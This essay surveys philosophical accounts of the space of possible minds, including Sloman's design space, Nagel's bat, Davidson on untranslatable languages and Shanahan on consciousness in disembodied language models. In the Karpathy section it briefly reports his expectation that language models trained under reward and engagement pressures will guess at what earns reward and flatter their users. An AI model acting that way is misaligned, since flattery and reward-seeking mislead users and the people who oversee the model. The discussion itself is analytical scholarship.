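# The Space of Possible Minds and the Limits of Human Judgement about Non-Human Intelligence

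## What the space of possible minds is

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist, arranged by how similar they are to one another. Human minds occupy one part of it. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) also includes other animals, extraterrestrial intelligences, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and any artificial intelligence that people might build. The phrase comes from "The structure of the space of possible minds", a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham. Since then, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have used the idea to study the limits of human judgement. They ask whether people would recognise a mind with an unfamiliar design, whether they could say what it is like or how able it is, and whether anyone could compare minds without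 using one kind as the standard.

Nobody has a definition of a mind that settles which things belong in the space of possible minds. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) acknowledges this in *The Universe of Minds* and provisionally defines a mind as an instance of intelligence with a store of knowledge about its environment. He then treats every mind as a computer program, which allows him to argue that there are infinitely many. This argument will convince only readers who already accept that software could reproduce a human or animal mind. Sloman, by contrast, had given up looking for a boundary in 1984.

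### Sloman's proposal

In the 1984 paper that the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman started from familiar differences. Adults differ from infants and from one another, and cultures differ too. Humans, chimpanzees, dogs and mice differ from one another and from machines, and two computers from the same production line behave differently if they run different programs. Sloman concluded that people should abandon the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without. He also rejected the idea of a smooth scale, such as one running from thermostats to professors, and wrote that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He expected it to have many divisions, and many extremes rather than the two of a spectrum.

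Variety alone would not rule out a single boundary between minds and everything else. Animals with backbones vary enormously, but the backbone still separates them from other animals. Sloman's better support comes from computing, where researchers had already explored many kinds of mechanism. An engineer can give a system a memory, then a model of its surroundings, then a record of its own past states, and each addition changes what the system can do. Anyone who wants a single boundary has to explain why one of these additions, rather than another, makes the system a mind.

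Sloman proposed replacing the line with a two-level research programme, which Yampolskiy summarises. At the descriptive level, researchers survey what different minds can do, including wholly internal processes such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem. At the exploratory level, they ask which mechanisms would explain those abilities. Sloman mostly had virtual machines in mind, which exist as running software, as a word processor does, and can't be found by looking at the circuits. Sloman told Ball he thought others had largely ignored the paper. Ball disagrees and reports that several leading AI researchers credit it with a catalytic effect, but he thinks the work of mapping the space of possible minds has scarcely begun.

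### Design space and niche space

A survey of abilities leaves out how the abilities fit together, which is mostly what Sloman's later work is about. He calls this a mind's architecture, meaning its parts, what each part does and how they interact. Computer scientists often use the word for the lowest level of physical machinery, but Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, uses it as people do when they talk about a building or a large organisation. In one restaurant kitchen, for example, each cook might prepare a whole dish, while in another, one cook grills, another makes sauces and a third assembles the plates. Diners may get the same dinner from both, but if the sauce cook falls ill, the second kitchen stops while the first can keep working.

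Sloman distinguishes between design space and niche space. Design space contains the possible architectures for things that behave. Niche space contains the possible sets of requirements and constraints that such things might have to satisfy, which may involve anything from finding food and avoiding predators to flying an airliner. He wants researchers to study how the two spaces are related, and he does not expect each niche to have only one suitable design. The diversity of living things suggests that quite different designs may satisfy the same requirements, so an architecture can be judged right only for a particular niche. Even then, the judgement usually involves trade-offs, because a faster design may be less precise, less general or more expensive to run.

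Sloman illustrates this with newborns. Some mammals can walk, find their mother's nipple and even run with the herd shortly after birth. A human infant can do none of this, but may grow up to be a quantum physicist. Which has the more powerful architecture depends on whether one means power now or the potential to gain power by learning, and Sloman thinks any comparison has to keep the two separate. His *Interacting Trajectories in Design Space and Niche Space* (2000) extends the point to evolution. Each species is part of the surroundings of others, so a change in one design alters the niches of its neighbours. The question of whether a change raises fitness usually has no single answer, because the new variant does better in some respects and worse in others. Engineers face the same problem, and Hawes, Wyatt and Sloman, writing about robots, call the trade-offs among designs for intelligent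 machines a major open issue for AI.

All this counts against the linear model of intelligence, the view that all intelligent beings fit at least roughly on one scale from less to more. Sloman's discontinuities are a separate reason to doubt a smooth scale. He grants that some changes to a design are smooth, such as an increase in processing speed, but others introduce a new kind of capability. His examples include a notation that lets a system build structures inside structures without limit, and the step from a reactive architecture to a deliberative one. A reactive system responds as soon as the conditions for a response occur, and Sloman suggests that insects may work like this. A deliberative system can represent several possible courses of action, compare them and choose one before it acts, which a reactive system cannot do however fast it runs.

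In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman describes many intermediate cases and does not claim that the step is a single leap. In some of these systems, one situation triggers both fighting and fleeing, and a competition between the two signals settles which happens. An observer might call that a choice, although the system never represented either future. So the divisions in his space may lie close together, and a lineage could cross them one after another.

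The psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue for one large functional discontinuity, between human and non-human minds. They argue that it runs through nearly every domain of cognition, from reasoning about spatial relations to deceiving members of one's own species, and that language and culture alone cannot explain it. They also accept Darwin's principle that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps, and they regard explaining how the difference could have evolved as a main task of cognitive science. Their claim and Sloman's can both be true. Penn and colleagues compare species alive today, and a wide gap between living species is compatible with a long series of extinct intermediates. Sloman is discussing possible designs, most of which no animal has ever had. However, his evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests. He thinks the discontinuities should be obvious from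 experience with software, which is an argument by analogy, and in the same 1996 paper he admits that researchers know little about the space of possible architectures.

### Yudkowsky's dot and Karpathy's cloud

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, maps the space of possible minds as a warning in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He puts all humans in a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much from one another. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than people and would still be people in some recognisable sense. A wider region holds the posthuman minds that transhumans could grow into. All these regions lie within a sphere of minds-in-general, which also includes artificial minds too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within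 a still larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection. Natural selection produces complicated organs, but Yudkowsky does not class it as a mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against generalising about what "AIs" will do, because doing so assumes that they form a natural class as humans do, when any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He argues that even among minds whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances of being false. This is a good reply to someone who bases a claim only on what he would do in the mind's place, but it is weaker against a claim supported by a reason. For example, if part of what we mean by a mind is that it acts on information about its surroundings, then every mind must have some way of getting information, however many minds there are.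 The number of possible minds also doesn't show which ones evolution or engineers are likely to produce, since nearly all of those designs will never exist.

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy starts from minds that exist. He places all animal intelligence, including human intelligence, at a single point or in "a little cloud", because one kind of optimisation pressure shaped it. Animals have to keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world. They compete for status and mates and live among allies and enemies, and failure at any one of many tasks can kill them. Different pressures shape a large language model, a program that learns to continue a passage by training on a great deal of text. Training first rewards it for imitating human writing. Developers then reward it for solving sets of problems, and companies keep the versions that bring more users back each day.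 Karpathy expects these pressures to produce an imitator that guesses at what will earn the reward, flatters its users, and has more uneven abilities than an animal.

He also notes that transformers, the networks behind current language models, differ from brain tissue, and that a model runs with fixed settings while an animal keeps learning. But he gives most weight to the pressures because he thinks they determine where development leads in the long run. He admits that the contrast is muddled, since language models are trained on human writing.

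In Sloman's terms, Karpathy describes two niches and infers two kinds of design from them. If Sloman is right that many architectures can satisfy the same requirements, this inference can narrow the possible designs but not settle which one is present. Testers can check whether a model's abilities are uneven. Karpathy also writes that a language model "deeply craves" the approval of the average user, but he infers this from how developers select models, which does not establish what a model experiences.

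How much space animals should take up on a map of possible minds depends on the map's purpose. Someone comparing language models with animals may be able to show all animals as a single point without losing much. Sloman wants AI researchers to study squirrels, weaver birds, elephants and spiders because these animals differ so much, so a map for his purposes would have to give animals most of the space.

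### What a drawn map assumes

A map of possible minds needs dimensions, and people have to choose them. Yampolskiy quotes an unusually explicit proposal by Ivan Havel for an "intelligence space" with one axis for every conceivable ability, whether human, machine, shared or unknown. Some abilities can be measured on a scale, some can only be judged in terms such as stronger or weaker, and others are either present or absent.

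The distance between two minds in this space can depend on how their abilities are scored. Suppose three animals have scores on two abilities: A has 2 and 2, B has 4 and 2, and C has 2 and 5. On a grid, A is two units from B and three from C, so B is its nearer neighbour. But if the first ability can only be ranked as stronger or weaker, B's 4 means only "above 2", and 10 would do as well. With a score of 10, B is eight units from A, so C becomes the nearer neighbour, although no animal has changed. The choice of axes has similar effects. Splitting memory into five abilities while leaving navigation as one makes differences in memory count for more.

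Havel's axes also record only what a mind can do, so two systems with identical abilities would share a point in his space, though they might be far apart in Sloman's design space. The smallness of Yudkowsky's dot depends on how much room the map gives each kind of mind. If every possible program gets an equal share, humans take up almost no room. If each kind gets room in proportion to the number of minds that have actually lived, or that somebody is likely to build, the drawing looks different. The maps are good for reminding people of possibilities, but they are poor evidence that one mind is further from ours than another.

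### Three questions that people run together

People who wonder about an unfamiliar creature or machine may be asking whether it has a mind, what that mind is like, or how capable it is compared with others. The answer to one of these questions often doesn't settle the others. Few people would say that a pocket calculator has a mind, even though it beats nearly everyone at long division, and few would deny that a newborn baby has one because it can do very little. Equally capable minds can also think differently, as when two pupils get the same marks in geometry but one reasons in pictures and the other in words.

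Capability and consciousness are separate questions, but their answers may be related. Shanahan asks how consciousness is distributed through the space, whether anything sufficiently intelligent must be conscious, and whether human-level intelligence requires consciousness. Treating capability and consciousness as the same thing assumes the answers to these questions without investigating them.

"What is it like?" also has two senses. It may be a question about organisation, meaning how the mind perceives, remembers and decides, or about experience, meaning whether anything feels some way to the creature and, if so, how. Sloman would treat the second question as part of the first. He thinks the notion of consciousness is too ill-defined for science, and recommends replacing questions about "it" with many questions about the capabilities of animals and machines with different designs. His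 test case is a disembodied artificial mathematician that looks for proofs, becomes anxious when one begins to look flawed and is delighted when it succeeds. It would never have toothache or feel the effort of walking uphill. He thinks arguing about whether its emotions are real is like denying that a circle is a "real" ellipse, and would rather list which types of consciousness and emotion its design allows.

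This approach is clear, but it has a limitation that Sloman acknowledges. Many philosophers believe that a complete account of a system's internal workings and behaviour could still leave open whether it feels anything. Sloman replies that the idea of an ingredient missing from such an account may be incoherent, like asking how fast the whole universe is moving left when every instrument moves with it. Anyone who finds that reply unconvincing will think that his questions cover organisation and capability very well but do not settle whether a system has experiences.

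### Ways of misjudging

Anthropocentrism is treating human abilities, or the human way of doing something, as the standard for all minds. For example, a dog owner is being anthropocentric if he decides that his dog has a poor memory for people because it ignores their photographs, without considering that it may recognize them by smell. Yampolskiy sees the same problem in IQ tests, which he calls highly biased against non-human intelligences.

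Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental qualities to something that lacks them, as when a driver says the car is sulking. It is harder to spot when some of the likeness may be real. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk ask why chimpanzee minds seem so human-like. They suggest that either chimpanzee minds resemble ours or the human mind is made to see a resemblance whether or not one exists. We would have the same impression in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right. Yudkowsky finds the same fault in people who predict what an arbitrary mind would do by imagining themselves in its place.

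Anthropocentrism tends to make people underrate an unfamiliar mind, while anthropomorphism tends to make them overrate it. One person can make both errors at once. For example, a dog owner may underestimate his dog's memory but also believe that it feels guilty when it misbehaves.

Even a fair test shows only performance, which is what a subject does on that occasion. The tester hopes to learn about competence, which is the subject's ability. In a school examination, a girl with a fever may fail a sum she could do the day before, and a boy may copy the right answer to a sum he has never understood. Sloman makes a related point about machines. Someone with a practical purpose may care only about observable performance, but whether a system can change its strategy when things go wrong depends on its internal monitoring and self-correction, which a run of easy successes will not reveal.

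### Which evidence bears on which question

The most direct evidence of capability is test scores, from animals or AI systems. These scores record performance, so a claim about competence also needs an argument that the test measured what it was supposed to measure. Mathematics bears on capability too, since a mathematician can prove what a definition of intelligence implies about scores and rankings, but the choice of definition comes before the proof.

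Researchers gather evidence about what a mind is like by varying a task to find out how an animal solves it, and by examining the computations inside an AI system while it produces an answer. Both methods can show that similar behaviour has different causes. They provide evidence about how a mind is organised, but drawing conclusions about experience from that evidence requires a theory of how organisation and experience are connected.

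The evidence is least direct on whether there is a mind at all. Philosophical argument can clarify what would count as an answer and show that a question contains a hidden assumption, as Sloman tried to do with the single boundary, but it cannot establish what a crow remembers. In a Turing test, a judge converses in writing with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. A pass shows that the machine can seem human in conversation, which Sloman places in a tiny part of niche space, but the same machine might be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely. Surveys record which things people believe have minds. If most respondents say that a chatbot has feelings, their answers are good evidence of what they believe, but are evidence about the chatbot only if there is some reason to think that people can tell.

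## Whether humans could recognise a mind very unlike their own

Philosophers disagree about whether a mind could be so unfamiliar that humans would never recognise it. Some argue that other creatures may have experiences or ideas that no human could grasp. Others reply that if we could make no sense of something, we would have no reason to call it a mind or its signals a language. If people studied a strange object for centuries and understood nothing about it, the two sides would disagree about whether they might have missed a mind.

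### Nagel's bat

The best-known argument that one creature's experience can lie beyond another's understanding comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*. He calls a creature conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. He chose bats because few people doubt that a fellow mammal has experiences, yet most bats perceive the world by sonar. They give out rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to work out the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of the things around them. His argument runs roughly like this:

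1. To conceive of what an experience is like, a person has to take up the point of view of the creature that has it, at least roughly.
2. People can do this only by drawing on their own experience, and nothing in human experience is enough like a bat's sonar.
3. People can learn any physical fact about a bat, because creatures with very different senses can all understand physical facts.
4. So a person could know all the physical facts about a bat and still have no conception of what its sonar is like for the bat.

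Nagel can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. He argues that physical facts are different. A Martian without sight could still understand lightning, because lightning is more than the flash that people see. Scientists learn what lightning is by setting aside how it looks to them, but if they set aside how sonar seems to the bat, they lose what they wanted to understand.

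The claim about human experience is the easiest to attack, and Nagel gives some reasons to doubt it. In a footnote he points out that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. He also allows that we can attribute general kinds of experience to bats, such as pain, fear and hunger. He proposes a new discipline that would describe the structure of experiences to people who can't have them. For example, someone blind from birth can learn that orange looks more like red than like blue. Nagel thinks such descriptions could go much further than they do now but would eventually leave something out.

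Nagel assumes in his bat argument that bats have experiences, so the argument can't show which creatures do. He observes that people gradually lose confidence that an animal has experiences as they move from mammals to wasps and flounders. He also imagines intelligent Martians, with minds very different from ours, who try and fail to conceive of human experience. They might conclude that there is nothing in particular it is like to be human, and we know they would be wrong. Humans who fail to conceive of a Martian's experience are in the same position, so their failure is not evidence that the Martian has none.

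Nagel concludes that there may be facts that humans could never represent, even if our species lasted for ever. He still thinks we have some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes, although we don't understand how they could be. He compares us to someone who locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. That person has good reason to think the caterpillar became the butterfly, but no idea how.

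### McGinn's cognitive closure

The blog Conscious Entities suggests that Nagel's conclusion partly inspired a wider theory by the philosopher Colin McGinn. In a 1989 paper, "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?", McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may grasp properties that a rat cannot, and a human may grasp properties that a monkey cannot. A property is no less real because a particular mind cannot grasp it.

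McGinn argues that humans cannot understand whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We learn about consciousness by introspection, which doesn't reveal how the brain produces it. We learn about the brain through the senses, which show us tissue and electrical activity but never an experience. Scientists can infer things they cannot perceive, but McGinn thinks they add only the concepts they need to explain what they perceive, and that consciousness will never be one of them.

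McGinn's claim about scientists is open to question. Researchers can record people's brain activity while asking them what they are experiencing, and must then explain how the recordings and the reports fit together. It isn't obvious that the concepts needed for that explanation are beyond them. McGinn is more convincing on the general point that a mind's architecture limits what it can think about. No dog will ever learn calculus, and it would be surprising if humans were the only animals without such limits.

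If McGinn is right about consciousness, humans will never have a theory that explains which unfamiliar architectures produce it. They would have to judge other creatures by their similarity to humans, a method that becomes less helpful as the differences grow.

### Wolpert on the limits of language and mathematics

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute considers wider limits than McGinn does. He distinguishes what people cannot know from what they cannot conceive. Nobody will ever find out how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand the question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of what a question is. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality requires something, as basic as questions and answers, that humans could never conceive of.

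Wolpert gives several reasons for suspecting that humans cannot understand all of reality. One is that brains use a great deal of energy, so he expects evolution to have given humans only the mental abilities that helped them survive, along with any by-products of those abilities. If understanding all of reality takes some further ability, we probably lack it. This inference is reasonable, but Wolpert has to assume that understanding reality does take a further ability, which is most of what he wants to show.

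Wolpert also argues statistically that humans probably lack the abilities needed to understand reality fully, since every other species on Earth lacks them. He appeals to Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next case from earlier ones. If all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the rule gives the next case a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of having it too. With a billion other species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude. The same calculation would make it almost certain that humans can't write, since no other species can.

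Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of human mathematics. Every statement and proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human speech has the same form, and people developed it to talk to one another, often about everyday matters such as hunting. Wolpert thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if a tool with that history could express everything about reality. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might also think it had exactly the right tool. He suggests that there could be proofs with infinitely many steps, or proofs whose steps form a continuous curve, and that minds able to use them might understand things we can't.

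However, people can use finite strings of symbols to reason about more than this argument suggests. There are more real numbers than finite strings, so in any one notation most real numbers have no name. Mathematicians can still prove things about all of them, for example that the square of a real number is never negative. Wolpert replies that mathematicians who reason this way about infinite structures are only pointing at them from outside. But they can point at these structures and prove theorems about them, and a paramecium can do neither with questions.

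Wolpert also faces the objection that his own essay consists of finite strings of symbols, so his argument may be subject to the limits it describes. He answers by citing the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians still trust their theorems, because the mere possibility of a hidden contradiction is no reason to give them up. This is a fair defence, but by the same standard the mere possibility of inconceivable truths is little reason to believe in them.

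He discusses recognition most directly when he asks whether apes, whales or octopuses might have their own equivalent of science that we are too limited to notice. He thinks not, because humans have transformed the planet with their science and any species with equally good science would have done so too. But he notices that a whale might understand as much as we do and still have no hands to build anything with. An alien mind might also have no wish to build anything, so a lack of visible works is weak evidence that there is no mind.

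Wolpert suggests asking a more capable mind, perhaps an extraterrestrial, a descendant of ours or an artificial intelligence, whether there are things we can't conceive of. If it said there are, we could understand that answer without understanding the things themselves, but only if we shared enough of a language to ask the question.

### Lem's *Solaris*

In *Solaris* (1961), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined people who never find a shared language with an alien ocean. The ocean covers nearly all of a distant planet and appears to be a single living thing. The planet circles two suns on a path that should be unstable, but the ocean seems to keep it stable. The ocean also raises enormous structures from its surface and lets them collapse. Generations of scientists have filled libraries with descriptions and theories of it, but they can't agree on what it is doing or whether it knows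 they are there.

When the crew of a research station fire X-rays into the ocean, living copies of people from their memories begin to appear on board. The narrator wakes to find a copy of a woman who killed herself years before. The ocean has evidently obtained very detailed information about the crew, but the crew can't tell whether the copies are a message, an experiment, a gift or something like a reflex.

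Lem's scientists have good evidence that something complicated is responding to them, and many believe it has a mind, but they have no idea what that mind is like. Even a shared language might not have been enough. In *Golem XIV*, Lem imagined a supercomputer that lectures humans in their own language and still can't make itself understood.

*Solaris* is useful for testing whether the idea of such an intelligence makes sense, but a novel can't show that one is likely, because its author decides what happens. Lem never reveals whether the ocean is thinking, so the reader has to judge from the same evidence as the scientists. Many readers feel that there must be an answer even if nobody in the book could ever discover it. Davidson and Shanahan both discuss at length whether that feeling is justified.

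### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

A conceptual scheme is a way of sorting experience into categories, and people sometimes suppose that aliens, or even distant human cultures, might have schemes with nothing in common with ours. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make good sense of this. He takes speakers of two languages to share a scheme if someone could translate one language into the other, so a wholly alien scheme would need a language that we couldn't translate at all. He then argues that we could never have grounds for believing in one:

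1. A creature that speaks a language must have many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions.
2. We can attribute such beliefs and intentions to a creature only if we can translate what it says.
3. We can translate what it says only if we assume that most of its beliefs are true by our own standards.
4. So we could never have grounds for saying that a creature speaks a language of which we can translate nothing.

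Davidson uses the example of two people watching a boat to show why understanding someone requires assuming agreement. The boat is a ketch, but one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably hasn't mistaken the boat and just uses the word "yawl" differently. His companion can work this out only by assuming that they see much the same boat. An interpreter who knows none of a stranger's words has to assume agreement about almost everything to make a start. Davidson calls this charity and says it is a condition of understanding anyone.

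Davidson argues against defining a language without reference to translation, for example as a set of sentences that fits the speaker's experience. He says that for a theory to fit all possible evidence is for it to be true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He doesn't think we understand truth in a language apart from translation. To state when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true, an English speaker says that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German. But this shows only that we couldn't state when an untranslatable sentence is true, and such a sentence could still be true.

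Davidson also imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything, since if they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated them correctly. This doubt seems excessive. If our translations of Saturnian had worked well for years in trade, science and ordinary conversation, we would have good reason to believe what Saturnians told us about the Plutonians, just as a colour-blind man has good reason to believe other people about colours.

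Davidson's argument is stronger when there is no go-between. Archaeologists classify Crete's undeciphered Linear A as writing, but they know that humans made it and that it resembles scripts they can read. They would have neither advantage with marks on a distant planet. They might find patterns in the marks, but this wouldn't be enough to show that the marks were writing, because crystals and tides also make patterns.

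Davidson's argument covers only language and the kind of thought that goes with it. An octopus may have a mind without speaking, and so may Lem's ocean. The conclusion is also about what we could have grounds to believe, and something may exist even if nobody has grounds to believe in it. Davidson thinks that if we can't make sense of saying that conceptual schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are all the same either, so he doesn't conclude that all speakers share one.

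In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, the philosopher Manuel Hernández Iglesias argues instead that Davidson's principle conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. A four-year-old's language, for instance, lacks the words to translate a lecture on inflation, yet the lecturer is certainly speaking, and the child may understand the same lecture fifteen years later. Hernández Iglesias thinks Davidson can reject wholly alien schemes without the principle, and he doesn't want to bring them back.

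### Nagel's reply to Davidson

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They can talk about many things, and we can translate what they say, but they will never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. Those truths would still be beyond them if no other humans existed. One of these people might suspect that the world has features that he and his companions could never grasp, and he would be right, although he couldn't give an example.

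Nagel then supposes that there could be beings who understand things we can't, just as we understand things the permanent nine-year-olds can't. These beings could truly say that some things are beyond us, and those things would still be there if the beings didn't exist. So there may be aspects of reality that we can't conceive of, whether or not anyone else can.

In Nagel's example, we can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, but they can't translate everything we say. Davidson mentions the possibility of one-way translation in a parenthesis and sets it aside. The example is a good reason to reject the idea that reality extends only as far as our concepts do. It is weaker evidence that we could recognise a wholly alien language, because the nine-year-olds share a great deal with us. They can see that we are speaking because they understand us when we talk about food or the weather.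 We might recognise more advanced beings in the same way, through the simpler parts of what they said. Davidson's problem would remain if we understood none of it.

### Shanahan's engineered encounters

People generally accept that one viewer may find a painting beautiful while another does not, and that neither has to be wrong. As Shanahan observes, consciousness doesn't seem to work like this. Either a creature can suffer or it can't, we think, whatever anyone decides. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, tries to free readers from this intuition, at least for the strangest cases. He argues as follows:

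1. Words for consciousness have meaning only through their connection with things that people can observe together, such as behaviour, bodies and brains.
2. People learned to use these words while living in a shared world, and they extend them to creatures that can't speak by seeing purpose in how those creatures move and act.
3. So it makes sense to ask whether an unfamiliar being is conscious only if people could, at least in principle, meet it in a shared world and interact with it.
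4. If no such meeting is possible, or if the being's behaviour would remain unintelligible to everyone, there is no hidden fact about its consciousness for people to miss.

The argument starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on private language. Suppose a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and nobody else could ever detect any sign of it. He has only his own impression that today's sensation is the same as before. Because he can't check whether he is using the sign correctly, it makes no difference how he uses it. Wittgenstein concludes that a word for something wholly private could have no use. Shanahan stresses that this is not a denial that people have sensations, or a claim that consciousness is an illusion.

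Shanahan uses the phrase "engineering an encounter" to mean arranging the right kind of meeting. For an octopus, this takes a wetsuit and scuba gear, which let a diver follow the animal, touch it, look it in the eye and put new objects within its reach. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith spent ten years watching octopuses and was left with no real doubt that they are conscious. He mentions their attention to unfamiliar things, their apparent moods, and their habit of throwing objects at one another. In a commissioned review of the science in 2021, Jonathan Birch and colleagues considered eight criteria for sentience and concluded with high confidence that octopuses meet seven. The UK Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient in law the following year, and protesters campaigned against a planned octopus farm.

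Some people still dissent, such as the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who doubts that octopuses regard one another as selves. But many people have changed how they talk about and treat octopuses on the basis of behaviour and nervous systems, without having to enter an octopus's mind. Shanahan's description of this change is persuasive, but people who believe there is a hidden fact about octopuses' minds can accept all of it and say that the divers and scientists were gathering evidence about what was already true.

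His harder example is a featureless white cube that explorers find on the Moon. It does nothing except give off an unusual pattern of heat. Back on Earth, scientists discover that the activity inside it is computation. After long study they identify two interacting processes. One simulates a world of objects in space, and the other controls one of those objects as if it were a body. Engineers then add an object to the simulated world and control it from outside. People can now approach the creature in the cube, offer it things, get in its way and see how it responds. They still don't know whether it is conscious, but they are in the same position as a diver who meets an octopus.

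Shanahan makes the scientists' task much easier than it might be, because the creature in the cube has a body, lives among objects and acts at roughly human speed. He admits that the story is fanciful and that a difference in speed alone could make an encounter difficult, as it would with a plant. If the computation had contained nothing like space or bodies, the engineers would have had nowhere to put their object.

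Shanahan's account must also cover people who are conscious but can't interact with anyone, such as patients with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed. He replies that an encounter is still possible in principle, since doctors might cure the patient. This lets him count such patients as conscious, but it relies on a very broad sense of "in principle".

### The void of inscrutability

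Shanahan uses a chart of the space of possible minds to explain what happens when no encounter is possible. One axis is how human-like a being is, and the other is its capacity for consciousness. He leaves empty the region for beings that are conscious but hardly human-like, and calls it the "void of inscrutability". He argues that if the best scientists could never make sense of a being's behaviour, the language of consciousness would not help anyone to describe or explain it, so that language doesn't apply. He therefore rejects the idea that some beings belong in the void but we can't find out which.

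This region of the chart is empty because of Shanahan's view of language, and the chart itself is not evidence that the region is empty. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) calls the diagram "philosophically problematic" and says that its purpose is purely rhetorical. He imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as a whole human society's and completely baffling. He places it at the bottom of the chart, next to a brick, because complexity is distinct from capacity for consciousness.

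It would be hard to know that a being was truly inscrutable. Shanahan can say that nothing is hidden about the consciousness of such a being, but we might never learn whether a given being is one. The scientists in *Solaris* have failed for generations to understand the alien ocean, but a successor might succeed next year. An encounter would then have been possible in principle all along, and anyone who had called the question of the ocean's consciousness meaningless would have been mistaken. A long record of failure therefore never shows that a being is permanently inscrutable.

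### Disembodied beings

Large language models are a hard case for Shanahan's account because they talk like people but have no bodies. In the 2024 paper, Shanahan concludes that a chatbot that only exchanges text is not even a candidate for consciousness, since nobody can be with it in a shared world. If a language model controlled a robot or a character in a virtual world, people could encounter it. It would then make sense to ask whether it was conscious, though the answer might be no.

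Shanahan is less firm in the 2025 paper. He still sees a strong case for refusing to apply words such as "conscious" to disembodied systems, but he now also gives an argument against refusing. People in every culture have talked about ghosts, spirits, angels and gods, so talk of minds without bodies may not be so far from ordinary language. He places chatbots at the very edge of the void, because they use language much as humans do but are stranger than a bee or an octopus in most other ways.

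Shanahan then asks what consciousness could be like for such a system, beginning with time. A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, computing each one separately. An operator could pause it between two tokens for a year without changing the answer, whereas nobody can pause a mouse that is running from a cat. Even so, Shanahan argues that nothing in the model's architecture rules out something like an awareness of the recent past and the near future, because the model uses the earlier conversation to produce each token and its whole task is to predict what comes next. A chatbot's experience, if it had any, would therefore not have to be a series of disconnected instants.

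Shanahan says that he is aiming here at poetic truth, as when an image in a novel rings true, rather than making a factual claim about chatbots. He expects the attempt to stretch the language of consciousness to breaking point. His appeal to ghosts and angels shows that people can talk about disembodied minds and understand one another, but it also creates a difficulty for him. Generations of confident talk about ghosts did not make them real, and the same may be true of conscious chatbots.

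### What a realist would answer

A realist about consciousness believes that whether a being has experiences is a fact, even if no one can discover it or talk about it. Nagel is a realist, and his Martians suggest an obvious reply to Shanahan. Suppose that they find human behaviour completely unintelligible and cannot interact with us. If they reasoned as Shanahan does, they would conclude that there is no fact about whether we are conscious, but we know that there is. Nagel calls it "the crudest form of cognitive dissonance" to deny the reality of what we can never describe or understand.

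Shanahan could answer that we are conscious according to our own language, which grew out of our shared life, and that the Martians' words are simply different. But the inscrutable beings might also share a life with one another. If our shared life is enough to make it true that we are conscious, it is hard to see why theirs should count for less just because we can't join in.

The realist can also question whether the way people learn a word limits what it applies to. We learn the word "hot" from stoves and bathwater, but it also applies to the centre of a star, which nobody will ever visit. Shanahan might reply that we know what it means for a star to be hot because physicists can explain how its temperature is related to a stove's. We have no such account of consciousness. This reply is serious, but it depends on the current state of science.

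The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If researchers confirmed a theory like that in humans and other animals, they could apply it to a living thing whose behaviour made no sense to them. Shanahan counts mechanisms as public evidence, so he could accept such a result, but the region he calls a void might then not be empty. But if McGinn is right, humans will never have a theory that fully explains consciousness, and the realist will have to accept that some minds may go unrecognised for ever.

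Realists can more easily explain how a whole community could be wrong about consciousness. In Shanahan's view, if an informed community agrees about whether a being is conscious, that agreement is all there is to the truth of the matter. This makes it hard to explain what a lone dissenter is claiming when she says that everyone else has overlooked a creature's pain. Shanahan acknowledges that her position is hard to reconcile with his philosophy. He can say that the others might change their minds when they learn more, but she is claiming that they are already wrong.

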